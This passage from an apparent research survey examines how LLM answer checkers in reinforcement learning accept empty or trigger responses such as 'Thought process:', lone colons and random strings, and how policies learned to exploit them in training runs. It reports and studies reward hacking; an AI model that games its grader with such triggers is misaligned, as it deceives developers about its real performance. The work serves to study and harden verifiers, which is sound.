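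Acceptance rates also vary by dataset. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 25.6% of trigger responses on MATH and 28.2% on AIME, but less than 5% on each of the other datasets. By contrast, o1 accepted 17.6% on GSM8K and 0.4% on AIME. A developer who checks a judge on only one dataset could easily miss the problem.

A blocklist of the ten strings would provide little protection either. Zhao and colleagues tried phrases with similar meanings on GPT-4o and got similar results. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of GSM8K questions, and "Solution:" with a colon on 36.6%, compared with 40.1% without the colon.

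### Judge size, written reasoning and the question

In the Qwen2.5 family, the false positive rate did not fall steadily as judges got larger. It was lowest for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but that model was useless as a checker because it rarely agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary responses beyond chance (a kappa of 0.10). The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 14-billion model had both a low false positive rate and the family's best agreement with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.92). Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend mid-sized judges, though this pattern comes from one model family and one prompt.

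They also tried two changes to the procedure. In the first, the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and they took the majority of five verdicts. In the second, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The table shows false positive rates averaged over the ten responses.

| Dataset | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and vote | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and vote | 7B, no question |
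|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 23.9% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

With reasoning, the larger Qwen model did better outside mathematics, but the smaller one did much worse, and its rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The Llama models mostly improved. Llama-3-8B's rate on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%, but Llama-3-70B's rate on GSM8K rose from 83.4% to 96.7%. The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so these shifts can't be attributed to either one. Voting can do little when a judge makes the same mistake on nearly every sample, and mixing different judges may not help much more. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the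 errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so heavily that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

Removing the question from the prompt worked much better. It cut the 72-billion-parameter model's false positive rate to zero on two mathematics datasets. The exception is NaturalReasoning, where the model still accepted half of the trigger responses. The comparison covers only false positives, and a grader may need the question to recognize some correct answers, such as when it specifies that an angle is in degrees. Zhao and colleagues recommend the shorter prompt for mathematics and advise caution elsewhere.

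### Thirteen patterns on 471 problems

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of tricks on smaller checkers. They took 471 problems from DeepScaleR, one of their mathematics training sets, and wrote 13 types of response. They drew one response of each type at random for each problem, giving 6,123 verdicts per checker. Two of the types, single symbols such as "{" and strings of random characters, copy what a policy had produced in one of their training runs. Most of the others contain no answer but claim to be correct, for example by repeating "correct" 20 times or by imitating a system message. One type claims that the answer is right and adds a vague justification.

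| Checker | Single symbols | Random characters | Claim with justification | Average of 13 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
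| The same model after fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Models specialised in mathematics did worse than general models of the same size, by a factor of ten at 72 billion parameters. This is a problem for a developer who picks a mathematics model because it is better at recognising equivalent formulas. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for checking improved its precision and recall on real answers. It also halved the model's acceptance of random characters, but the average acceptance rate over all 13 types rose by half.

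The two xVerify models stand out from the other checkers in the table, which write reasoning before giving a verdict. The xVerify models output only the verdict, and Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons this could make them harder to mislead. First, there is no written reasoning for a misleading response to influence before the verdict. Second, training on a plain correct-or-incorrect label may teach a checker to ignore surface features, while learning to write long explanations can lead it to pick up accidental associations with style.

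Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a direct verdict alone does not make a checker resistant. Their Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judges output a single word and accepted most trigger responses. Su and colleagues' checker also outputs a single word and accepted 1.1%, but it had been fine-tuned on labelled answers, as had xVerify. The most resistant checkers in the two studies combine a direct verdict with fine-tuning. They also differ from the rest in training examples, labels and prompts, and neither study trains one model on the same examples in both output formats.

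### Replacing a response and adding to one

Both probes replaced the policy's entire response with the trigger. In practice, a policy may write a full solution, get the wrong answer and add a trigger phrase at the end. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) measured both cases in *AdvJudge-Zero*. Their triggers, found by an automated search, are short strings that resemble text a language model might write unprompted. They tested six general judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four of Zhao and colleagues' five datasets.

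When the strings replaced the response, the false positive rate exceeded 90% for 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This rate counts a question as a failure if the judge accepts any string in the collection. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the collection held 936 strings, which together succeeded on 99.85% of questions. The best single string succeeded on 32.7%, and the best ten together on 61.5%. A policy that has settled into one habit is closer to the single string than to the collection, so the 90% figure is an upper bound on a judge's exposure. Typical strings were still effective, with a median rate of 30.3%. The string "Okay," including the comma, made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of wrong responses, depending on the dataset.

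For the second case, Li and colleagues wrote a definite wrong answer in an ordinary sentence and put one string after it. They used 50 questions from each dataset and again counted an attack as successful if any of the strings worked. The success rate was 58.1% against Omni-Judge, 27.5% against Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23% against the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero against Su and colleagues' checker.

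The lower rates make sense because a definite wrong answer gives the judge something that contradicts the reference. How much these rates matter depends on what the checker reads. A guard that rejects responses without an extractable answer stops a bare colon, but not a wrong answer followed by a phrase. Text after the answer box reaches a checker that reads the whole response, as xVerify does, but not one that receives only the contents of the box.

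### Conflicting figures for the same checkers

The three studies test some of the same models, but some of their results differ widely. The last column of this table gives the range over four datasets when Li and colleagues reran Zhao and colleagues' ten responses.

| Checker | Zhao and colleagues, average (highest) | Huang and colleagues, single symbols | Li and colleagues, any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
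| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% (90.9%) | 0.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% (31.0%) | 8.3% | 13.8–93.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% (87.0%) | 5.9% | 0.00–0.02% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% (54.1%) | Not tested | 0.00–0.34% |
| Su and colleagues' checker | 1.1% (11.5%) | Not tested | 0.00–0.63% |

The counting method could explain much of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B. Ten responses that each succeed on about 13% of GSM8K questions can together succeed on most of the questions if they succeed on different ones.

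The results for Qwen2.5-72B are harder to reconcile. Huang and colleagues found that it accepted a single symbol on about two of 471 problems, while Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted each of their four near-empty responses on at least 70% of MATH questions. Both studies divide by all the questions they asked, so the denominators don't explain the difference. Written reasoning probably doesn't either, since Zhao and colleagues measured acceptance rates on MATH of 81.0% with reasoning and 78.7% without.

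The prompt is the best candidate for explaining the conflict. In their accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues left the question out for models without fine-tuning and told them to mark nonsense as wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the question was enough to bring Qwen2.5-72B down to 2.8% on MATH. The 72-billion model also stopped being worse than the 7-billion one on mathematics, which fits the order that Huang and colleagues found. If Huang and colleagues' probe used the same prompt as their accuracy tests, most of the conflict disappears. They do not state which prompt the probe used, but they describe pairing each response with the original problem, which may mean that the prompt included the question.

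Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues roughly agree on General-Verifier. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a full stop, comma or colon on 1% to 8% of MATH questions, close to the 5.9% that Huang and colleagues found for single symbols. The 87% rate was for "Thought process:", which is not among Huang and colleagues' 13 types. The near-zero rate in *AdvJudge-Zero* is odd because Li and colleagues counted a success if the judge accepted any of ten responses, and "Thought process:" was one of them. Their rate on AIME should therefore be above 87%, but it was 0.00%. They left out questions on which a judge had already accepted a wrong response, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because at least 887 AIME questions remained for every judge and Zhao and colleagues' AIME set has only 933.

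Output format is a more plausible reason. Li and colleagues determined each verdict by comparing the judge's scores for "Yes" and "No" at the first generated token. General-Verifier's own prompt calls for reasoning first and a decision at the end, so its first token may be a poor guide to the eventual verdict. Omni-Judge also starts with other text, and its rate on the same ten responses also collapsed. Su and colleagues' checker outputs YES or NO immediately, and the two studies' rates for it agree to within a percentage point on the datasets they share.

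This explanation remains unconfirmed. Li and colleagues checked 2,200 prompts and found the decision at the first token every time, which would count against the explanation if the check included General-Verifier. The strings from their search also moved Omni-Judge's first-token verdict to "Yes" on more than 96% of questions in three datasets, so reading the first token can detect at least some attacks. In any case, they don't present General-Verifier as safe. When they used its own prompt and tried ten responses that imitated the prompt's layout, at least one succeeded on 32 of 100 MATH problems. Policies trained against General-Verifier also learned to exploit it.

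These figures all come from models released in 2025 or earlier. A brief search found no repeat of the probes on judges released in 2026, and Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey still uses the rates for Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1. Newer judges may well do better, but model size had an uneven effect in these experiments, which is a reason not to assume so.

### Why a checker might accept an empty answer

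Nobody has established the cause. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the question itself and compared the reference answer with its own solution. When the two matched, it output YES regardless of the response it was meant to grade. They suggest that large models do this more often, which would explain why acceptance rises at 32 and 72 billion parameters and why removing the question helps. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies a related problem in question answering, where a judge's own knowledge interferes with following the reference.

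The results across datasets only partly fit this idea. A judge that relies on its own solution should accept blanks most often on easy questions, where that solution usually matches the reference. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5-72B do accept more blanks on GSM8K than on AIME, but Llama-3-70B and Claude 4 Sonnet accept fewer. A judge that outputs one word also has little space to work through an Olympiad problem, yet Llama-3-70B accepted a blank on 95.1% of AIME questions. Its verdict may instead depend on whether the reference looks like a reasonable answer to the question. This would also require having the question in the prompt, but the judge wouldn't need to solve it.

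For smaller models, Zhao and colleagues propose a different explanation, which describes the curve but which they did not test. They suggest that the 0.5-billion-parameter model compares strings literally, so it rejects nearly every answer that looks different from the reference. Models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters detect loose similarity but can't verify it, so they accept too much. Models of 7 to 14 billion compare answers well enough to reject those that don't match.

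Checkers that write reasoning can also supply a missing answer. In one case from Huang and colleagues, the reference was 0.3 and the extracted answer was a lone "{". In its reasoning, the checker described the answer as a set containing 0.3, treated that set as equivalent to the number, and marked the response correct. It seems to have used the reference answer to fill in the response. That could explain why written reasoning raised acceptance for the smaller Qwen model, but not why most Llama results improved.

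A judge may also lean towards YES when it has little to go on. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that its three best small judges, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models, accepted a wrong solution in 60% to 65% of their errors, and links this to a "default accept" bias. That share depends partly on how many wrong solutions the test contained. Gupta and Joshi cite similar evidence from responses on which checkers disagreed, most of which were wrong. But a general lean towards YES does not explain the sharp drop when the question is removed from the prompt.

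Giving the judge a deliberately wrong reference answer would help separate these explanations. A judge that compares the reference with its own solution should then reject a blank response, while one that accepts by default should accept it about as often as before.

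## How training finds and amplifies a false positive

Static probes measure how often a checker accepts a fixed set of responses, but training keeps changing the responses. Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's wrong responses is a lone colon, and the checker accepts every colon but no other wrong response. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, which looks excellent. In a run the size of Huang and colleagues', with 8,192 responses per step, the policy would write several colons at each early step, and each would receive the full reward. The damage depends on whether training makes colons more common, which the 0.1% rate doesn't measure.

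### Eight responses to one question

In GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses earn 0 and the eighth, which is just a colon, earns 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The colon's advantage is 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If k of the eight responses earn 1, each of them gets an advantage of √((8 − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(8 − k)).

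| Responses that earn 1 | Advantage of each | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when it is the only one in its group of samples to be marked correct. This is useful when that answer is the first real solution to a hard question. But if the grader wrongly accepts an answer consisting of a single colon, training reinforces it just as strongly, because the algorithm uses only the reward of 1 and has no other information about whether the answer is right.

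As colons spread, the pressure shifts to the responses without them. If seven of the eight responses in a group are colons and the other is an honest attempt that fails, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. If the attempt succeeds, all eight responses are rewarded and every advantage is zero, so nothing in the reward favors the correct solution or moves the policy away from colons. A KL penalty would still pull the policy towards the starting model, and questions on which the colon fails would still produce some differences in reward.

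Common variants of the algorithm don't change this. Gupta and Joshi describe Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation. A single colon in a group of eight would then get +0.875, and each of four successes would get +0.5, so rarity matters less. A group of eight colons still gives zero. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups with identical rewards.

### What J predicts

A checker that makes random mistakes also rewards some wrong responses, and each can get +2.65. But the next mistake favours a different wrong response, so the updates have no common direction and largely cancel out.

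The quantity 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, introduced earlier as the signal left for training, measures what survives. Statisticians call it Youden's index, J. If a share p of the policy's responses is correct, the average reward is m = ρ⁺ + Jp. J is the gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong responses, and dividing it by the standard deviation gives

J / σ, with σ = √(m(1 − m)),

a result that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived for large groups. When J is positive, training makes correct responses more likely. At zero it has no direction, and below zero it favours wrong responses. In their simplified model without a KL penalty, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier. Noise affects only the speed, and a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps.

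J is about 0.90 for the rule-based MATH-500 checker mentioned earlier and 0.50 for the model-based one. Gupta and Joshi take the underlying error rates from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). If the errors were random, training with either checker would teach the policy to solve the problems, but it would take longer with the model-based one.

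How much longer depends on how hard the questions are. When half of the responses are correct, the gap J/σ is 1.80 for the rules and 1.02 for the model. When only a tenth are correct, it is 3.14 for the rules and still 1.03 for the model. The rules give few rewards on hard questions, so σ is small and each success stands out. The model also rewards a third of the wrong responses, which makes the rare successes harder to distinguish.

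### Experiments that flip rewards at random

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. Unit tests determined the true reward, which they then flipped with fixed probabilities. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives the average over five runs per setting after 1,410 steps.

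| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time. The two settings with a J of 0.3 also show that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The formula accounts for this at the start of training, when the gap J/σ is about 1.6 with false negatives only and 0.7 with false positives only. Rad and colleagues' result for the end of training is the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives, but none of these runs came close to solving everything. The runs also ended too early to show whether the noisy ones would catch up. With a KL penalty they might never catch up, because in the same model the policy then settles at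 an accuracy that depends on J.

Gupta and Joshi collect other experiments that show similar tolerance. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. In a different study, flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups lowered the score by less than 2 points, but flipping them for 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. In the worked example, flipping every reward in a group of failures gives all eight responses a 1 and leaves the update at zero, whereas flipping one reward gives a wrong response an advantage of +2.65. This may explain why individual flips did more damage.

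The tolerance varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when experimenters flipped 30% of rewards, even though J was 0.4. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced reference answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often in 96 attempts. Qwen models improved on new problems even when nearly all the references were wrong, whereas Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems.

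Qwen's apparent robustness may partly come from what it had already learned. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that such gains fail to transfer to Llama or OLMo models and attributes them to contamination. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Since Qwen's MATH-500 score improves even under random rewards, researchers can't use it to measure how much noise training tolerates.

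### Where J stops working

J's predictive power depends on two assumptions. The first is that error rates are the same for every question and response, and the second is that flips don't depend on which response the policy samples. Cai and colleagues, who state both assumptions, point out that phrases that fool a checker violate the first and can partly violate the second.

They also tried a milder violation. The false positive rate was 20% throughout, but the false negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, and a given response always received the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J lay between 0.35 and 0.75 and accuracy should therefore have risen.

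For a trigger, J measured before training is close to useless, because training can change the distribution of responses it was measured on. In the opening example, J starts at 0.999, which is almost perfect. If training then fills the policy's wrong responses with colons, the false positive rate approaches 1 and J approaches zero.

J also treats "correct" and "wrong" as things whose probabilities training adjusts directly, but a policy can only attempt the problem, which succeeds with probability p, or write the trigger, which is rewarded with probability t. If a share f of its responses contains the trigger, the average reward is ft + (1 − f)p, and the trigger earns (1 − f)(t − p) more than that. The trigger therefore becomes more common whenever t exceeds p. With p at 0.2 and t at 1, a rare trigger has an average normalized advantage of about +2. But p also rises as training reinforces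 correct solutions, so the outcome depends on how quickly the trigger spreads relative to how quickly p rises.

### Planted triggers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can determine the true answer, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. In the word experiments, any response that contained a chosen word received a reward of 1, whether or not its answer was correct. The models generated four responses to each question, and training ran for 500 steps. The table gives their accuracy after training on 500 new questions.

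| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false positives, 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
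| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rewarding half of all wrong responses at random lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.4 points. Rewarding responses for containing the word "python" reduced it to 0.6%, far below its starting level. The "python" verifier never rejects a correct answer, so its J cannot be negative, and the analysis for random errors would rule out any fall in accuracy.

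The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned more than the words themselves. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the model opened with "Certainly!" and then solved the problem much as before. With "python", it wrote code, made up the output, and gave that number as its answer. In the example Egashira and colleagues print, the model answered −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637.

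The plateaus fit the worked example. With the 10% tolerance, the false positive rate approached 1 by about step 50, rewards were identical within nearly every group, and learning stalled. With "Certainly", accuracy also rose for a while, then leveled off below what a correct verifier achieves.

In other runs, the policy did not exploit the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw did no harm. Egashira and colleagues also tested verifiers that rewarded the trigger only some of the time. When the verifier rewarded "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word, and the training curve was close to that of a correct verifier.

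A trigger that works only some of the time leaves some incentive to answer correctly. If the grader accepts wrong answers containing "python" 80% of the time, they earn 0.8 on average and a correct answer earns 1, so being correct adds 0.2. At a 50% acceptance rate, it adds 0.5. The incentive disappears completely only if the trigger always works.

Deliberate false negatives did much less damage, in contrast to Cai and colleagues' result. The models learned to avoid these errors, just as they learned to produce the false positives. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common LaTeX marker, the models dropped the marker and reached 85.2% and 93.0%. When it rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo misled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

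A lower initial error rate did not guarantee a better result either. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts nearby answers and removed half of its tolerance range, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

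### Frequency and conditional advantage

To find out why some training runs collapse and others plateau, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, training one model for each. They recorded how often each phrase appeared before training and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of responses containing the phrase, calculated with the true rewards. A positive value means responses with the phrase tend to be better than others to the same question. They give four examples.

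| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage. The rarer one disappeared during training and did no harm, while the more common one led the model to repeat its instructions without answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or fairly rare, because they spread along with correct solutions.

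Gupta and Joshi say that the damage follows the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage. Both factors matter, but Egashira and colleagues don't report such a formula, and the four examples don't fit it. The products for "let me verify" and "reason step by" differ only slightly, at −0.008 and −0.017, while the outcomes are 0.89 and 0.02. Gupta and Joshi also explain the result for the trigger that is rewarded half the time by a conditional advantage that is too low, but that advantage is determined by the true rewards and does not depend on how often the trigger is rewarded.

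The theory behind J may explain why frequency matters. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of response all earn the full reward, the one that is most common at the start becomes more common and the others become rarer. They derived this for different correct solutions, but the algorithm cannot distinguish a trigger that always earns the full reward from a correct solution. Honest solutions can therefore displace a rare trigger even if it works every time.

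All the phrases in this experiment appeared in 5% to 15% of initial responses, so "rare" here means about one in twenty. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a blank response that appears once in 1,000. The words and phrases are also artificial, and each earned a reward on every question, while a real checker may accept a trigger on some questions and reject it on others.

### When false positives reinforce themselves

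Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply part of one. They assume a fixed verifier with no false negatives and follow the exact gradient of the average reward, without GRPO's normalisation. Let G be the correct responses, H the wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and N the rejected ones. For each group, the vector s is the direction of parameter change that most increases the logarithm of the group's probability. If a is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, and q is the share of those that are wrong, then the odds of H against G change at the rate

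d/dt log(P(H)/P(G)) = a(1 − a) [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The second term in the brackets is never negative. It grows with q because wrong responses contribute more to the update when they make up a larger share of the accepted responses, and the update then favours still more wrong responses. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour false positives over correct responses. If it is negative enough to outweigh the second term, the share of false positives shrinks.

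The average reward rises in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor with access only to the prompts, responses, rewards and quantities computed from them cannot determine whether the accepted responses include wrong ones, because the training record would look the same if they were all correct. Detecting the problem requires outside information about correctness, which can be as simple as a person reading the responses and seeing that they are just colons.

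### What makes a false positive exploitable

Training can reinforce a trigger only if the policy can produce it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so there was nothing to reinforce. Triggers that are hard to produce raise the false positive rate less. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded responses whose length fell within a set interval, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%. It was higher for lengths near 300, where the policy's normal responses ended up anyway.

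Even a systematic error may give the policy nothing to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) found that the flawed tests supplied with a set of programming problems inflated the training reward by 8.4 points and left accuracy on other problems unchanged. False positives did not increase over 800 steps, so the policy did not learn to write more of the programs that the tests wrongly passed.

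The trigger also has to earn reward reliably, and comparing t with p gives a rough threshold. In Zhao and colleagues' probe, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME questions, so a policy that solves 20% of those questions would earn more than four times as much reward by writing the phrase. Su and colleagues' checker accepted a blank on 11.5% of NaturalReasoning questions, its worst result, so a blank would earn more reward only for a policy that solves fewer than 11.5% of them.

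Exploitation is most likely when genuine reward is scarce. A trigger gets +2.65 if the other seven responses fail, but only +0.38 if six of them are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which the policy could overwrite its own evaluator. Early attempts failed, and the policy went back to solving problems. Later attempts succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was hard to earn. Developers often add a model-based checker to train on harder questions, where correct responses are rarest and a trigger therefore gains the most.

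## Training runs in which an answer checker was exploited, and runs in which it was not

Egashira and colleagues planted their triggers, so they knew in advance what a policy could exploit. In ordinary training, a policy has to find a checker's weakness by chance while it samples answers. Three studies report runs in which a policy did this against a working answer checker, and runs in which it did not. Some of the runs without exploitation used checkers that had done badly in static probes.

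### A judge that rewarded "Thought Process:"

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection of questions and answers from the web. The policy wrote four responses to each question, and Qwen2.5-72B judged every response, with no rule-based checker running first. One pass through the data took about 234 batches.

During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions from the same source. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Together with a few similar openings, these phrases made up 99.2% of the responses. None of these phrases contains an answer, yet the judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

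The run included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which was too weak to prevent this. If a policy always writes the same response, its KL divergence from the starting model is −log p, where p is the starting model's probability of writing that response. If p is one in a million, the divergence is about 14 and the penalty about 0.14, while the phrase receives a reward of about 0.9. The actual trade-off was somewhat different because Zhao and colleagues also normalised the rewards, but the penalty would have had to be several times larger to matter.

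### A fallback that accepted symbols and random characters

Huang and colleagues compared several checkers under the same conditions. Their policy was also Qwen2.5-7B. Each step used 1,024 questions with eight responses each, and there was no KL penalty. Hugging Face's rules checked each answer first, and a model checked only the answers the rules rejected. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled 1,000 training questions, generated new responses and scored them with GPT-4o to get an oracle reward they could compare with the training reward.

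In a run on DeepScaleR with a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter checker, the training reward and the oracle reward stayed close for about 450 steps. The training reward then surged, while the oracle reward fell steeply towards the end of the run and benchmark accuracy collapsed. Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. In one example, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy's answer was a random string. The checker began to restate the task, copied out the string, broke off, and judged the two answers mathematically equivalent.

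The random string reached the checker as the extracted answer. A guard that returns 0 whenever extraction fails would therefore not have caught it.

The policy exploited the same checker on two other datasets. The scores below are from each run's best checkpoint. They are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for the first two datasets and GPQA-Diamond scores for the third.

| Training data | Step at which the rewards diverged | Rules only | Fine-tuned checker as fallback | General-Verifier as fallback |
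|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | About 450 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | About 400 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | About 200 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

Exploitation began earlier on datasets where Hugging Face's rules accept fewer correct answers. The rules accept 94% of correct responses on DeepScaleR, 88% on Skywork-OR1 and 47% on WebInstruct-Verified. An exploit may spread faster when real attempts to solve the problem receive less reward, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and three runs are too few to separate the causes.

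The best checkpoint trained on WebInstruct-Verified scored slightly below the untrained model's 36.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a difference of one question out of 198. The run produced no measurable benefit at any point, so stopping before step 200 would have avoided the visible exploit without producing a better model. On DeepScaleR, stopping early would have left a policy about as good as the one trained with rules alone.

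### Twenty runs with the same judge

Estimating how often training collapses takes more than one run. Li and colleagues repeated one experiment with ten random seeds on MATH and ten on GSM8K. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and Qwen3-30B judged every response. Each MATH run trained on 500 problems for 500 steps and produced 8,000 responses. The oracle was a program that searched each response for the reference answer, either as text or as an equal number.

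Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if at least 200 of its responses, or 2.5%, were false positives. Five of the ten MATH runs and three of the ten GSM8K runs collapsed. On MATH, the average number of false positives per run passed 200 near step 200 and ended at 655, with a standard deviation of 1,286, so a few runs must account for most of them. The GSM8K runs were similarly uneven. Their median was 86 false positives, but the published totals imply about 6,640 across all ten runs, at least 5,200 of which must come from the three that collapsed.

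Empty responses made up 88% of the 13,190 false positives. Another 33 on MATH and more than 200 on GSM8K imitated a chat layout, for instance by repeating phrases such as "You are a helpful assistant". The remaining false positives, over a thousand, are harder to interpret because the oracle can err in both directions. It can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form, which inflates the false-positive count, and it can find a reference answer of "5" inside "15", which lowers the count. Neither error can occur with an empty response, so the main finding doesn't depend on the oracle's quality.

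A stronger policy exploited the judge less. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, three runs on MATH produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, and 85% of the rewarded responses were correct. All three counts are below 200, but they are probably not comparable with the earlier ones, because these runs must have contained fewer responses, so 200 false positives would be a larger share of them. At 85% precision, an average of 150 false positives implies about 850 correct responses, while the 0.5-billion-parameter policy averaged over 1,200 correct responses, even though Li and colleagues report that the larger policy solved more problems.

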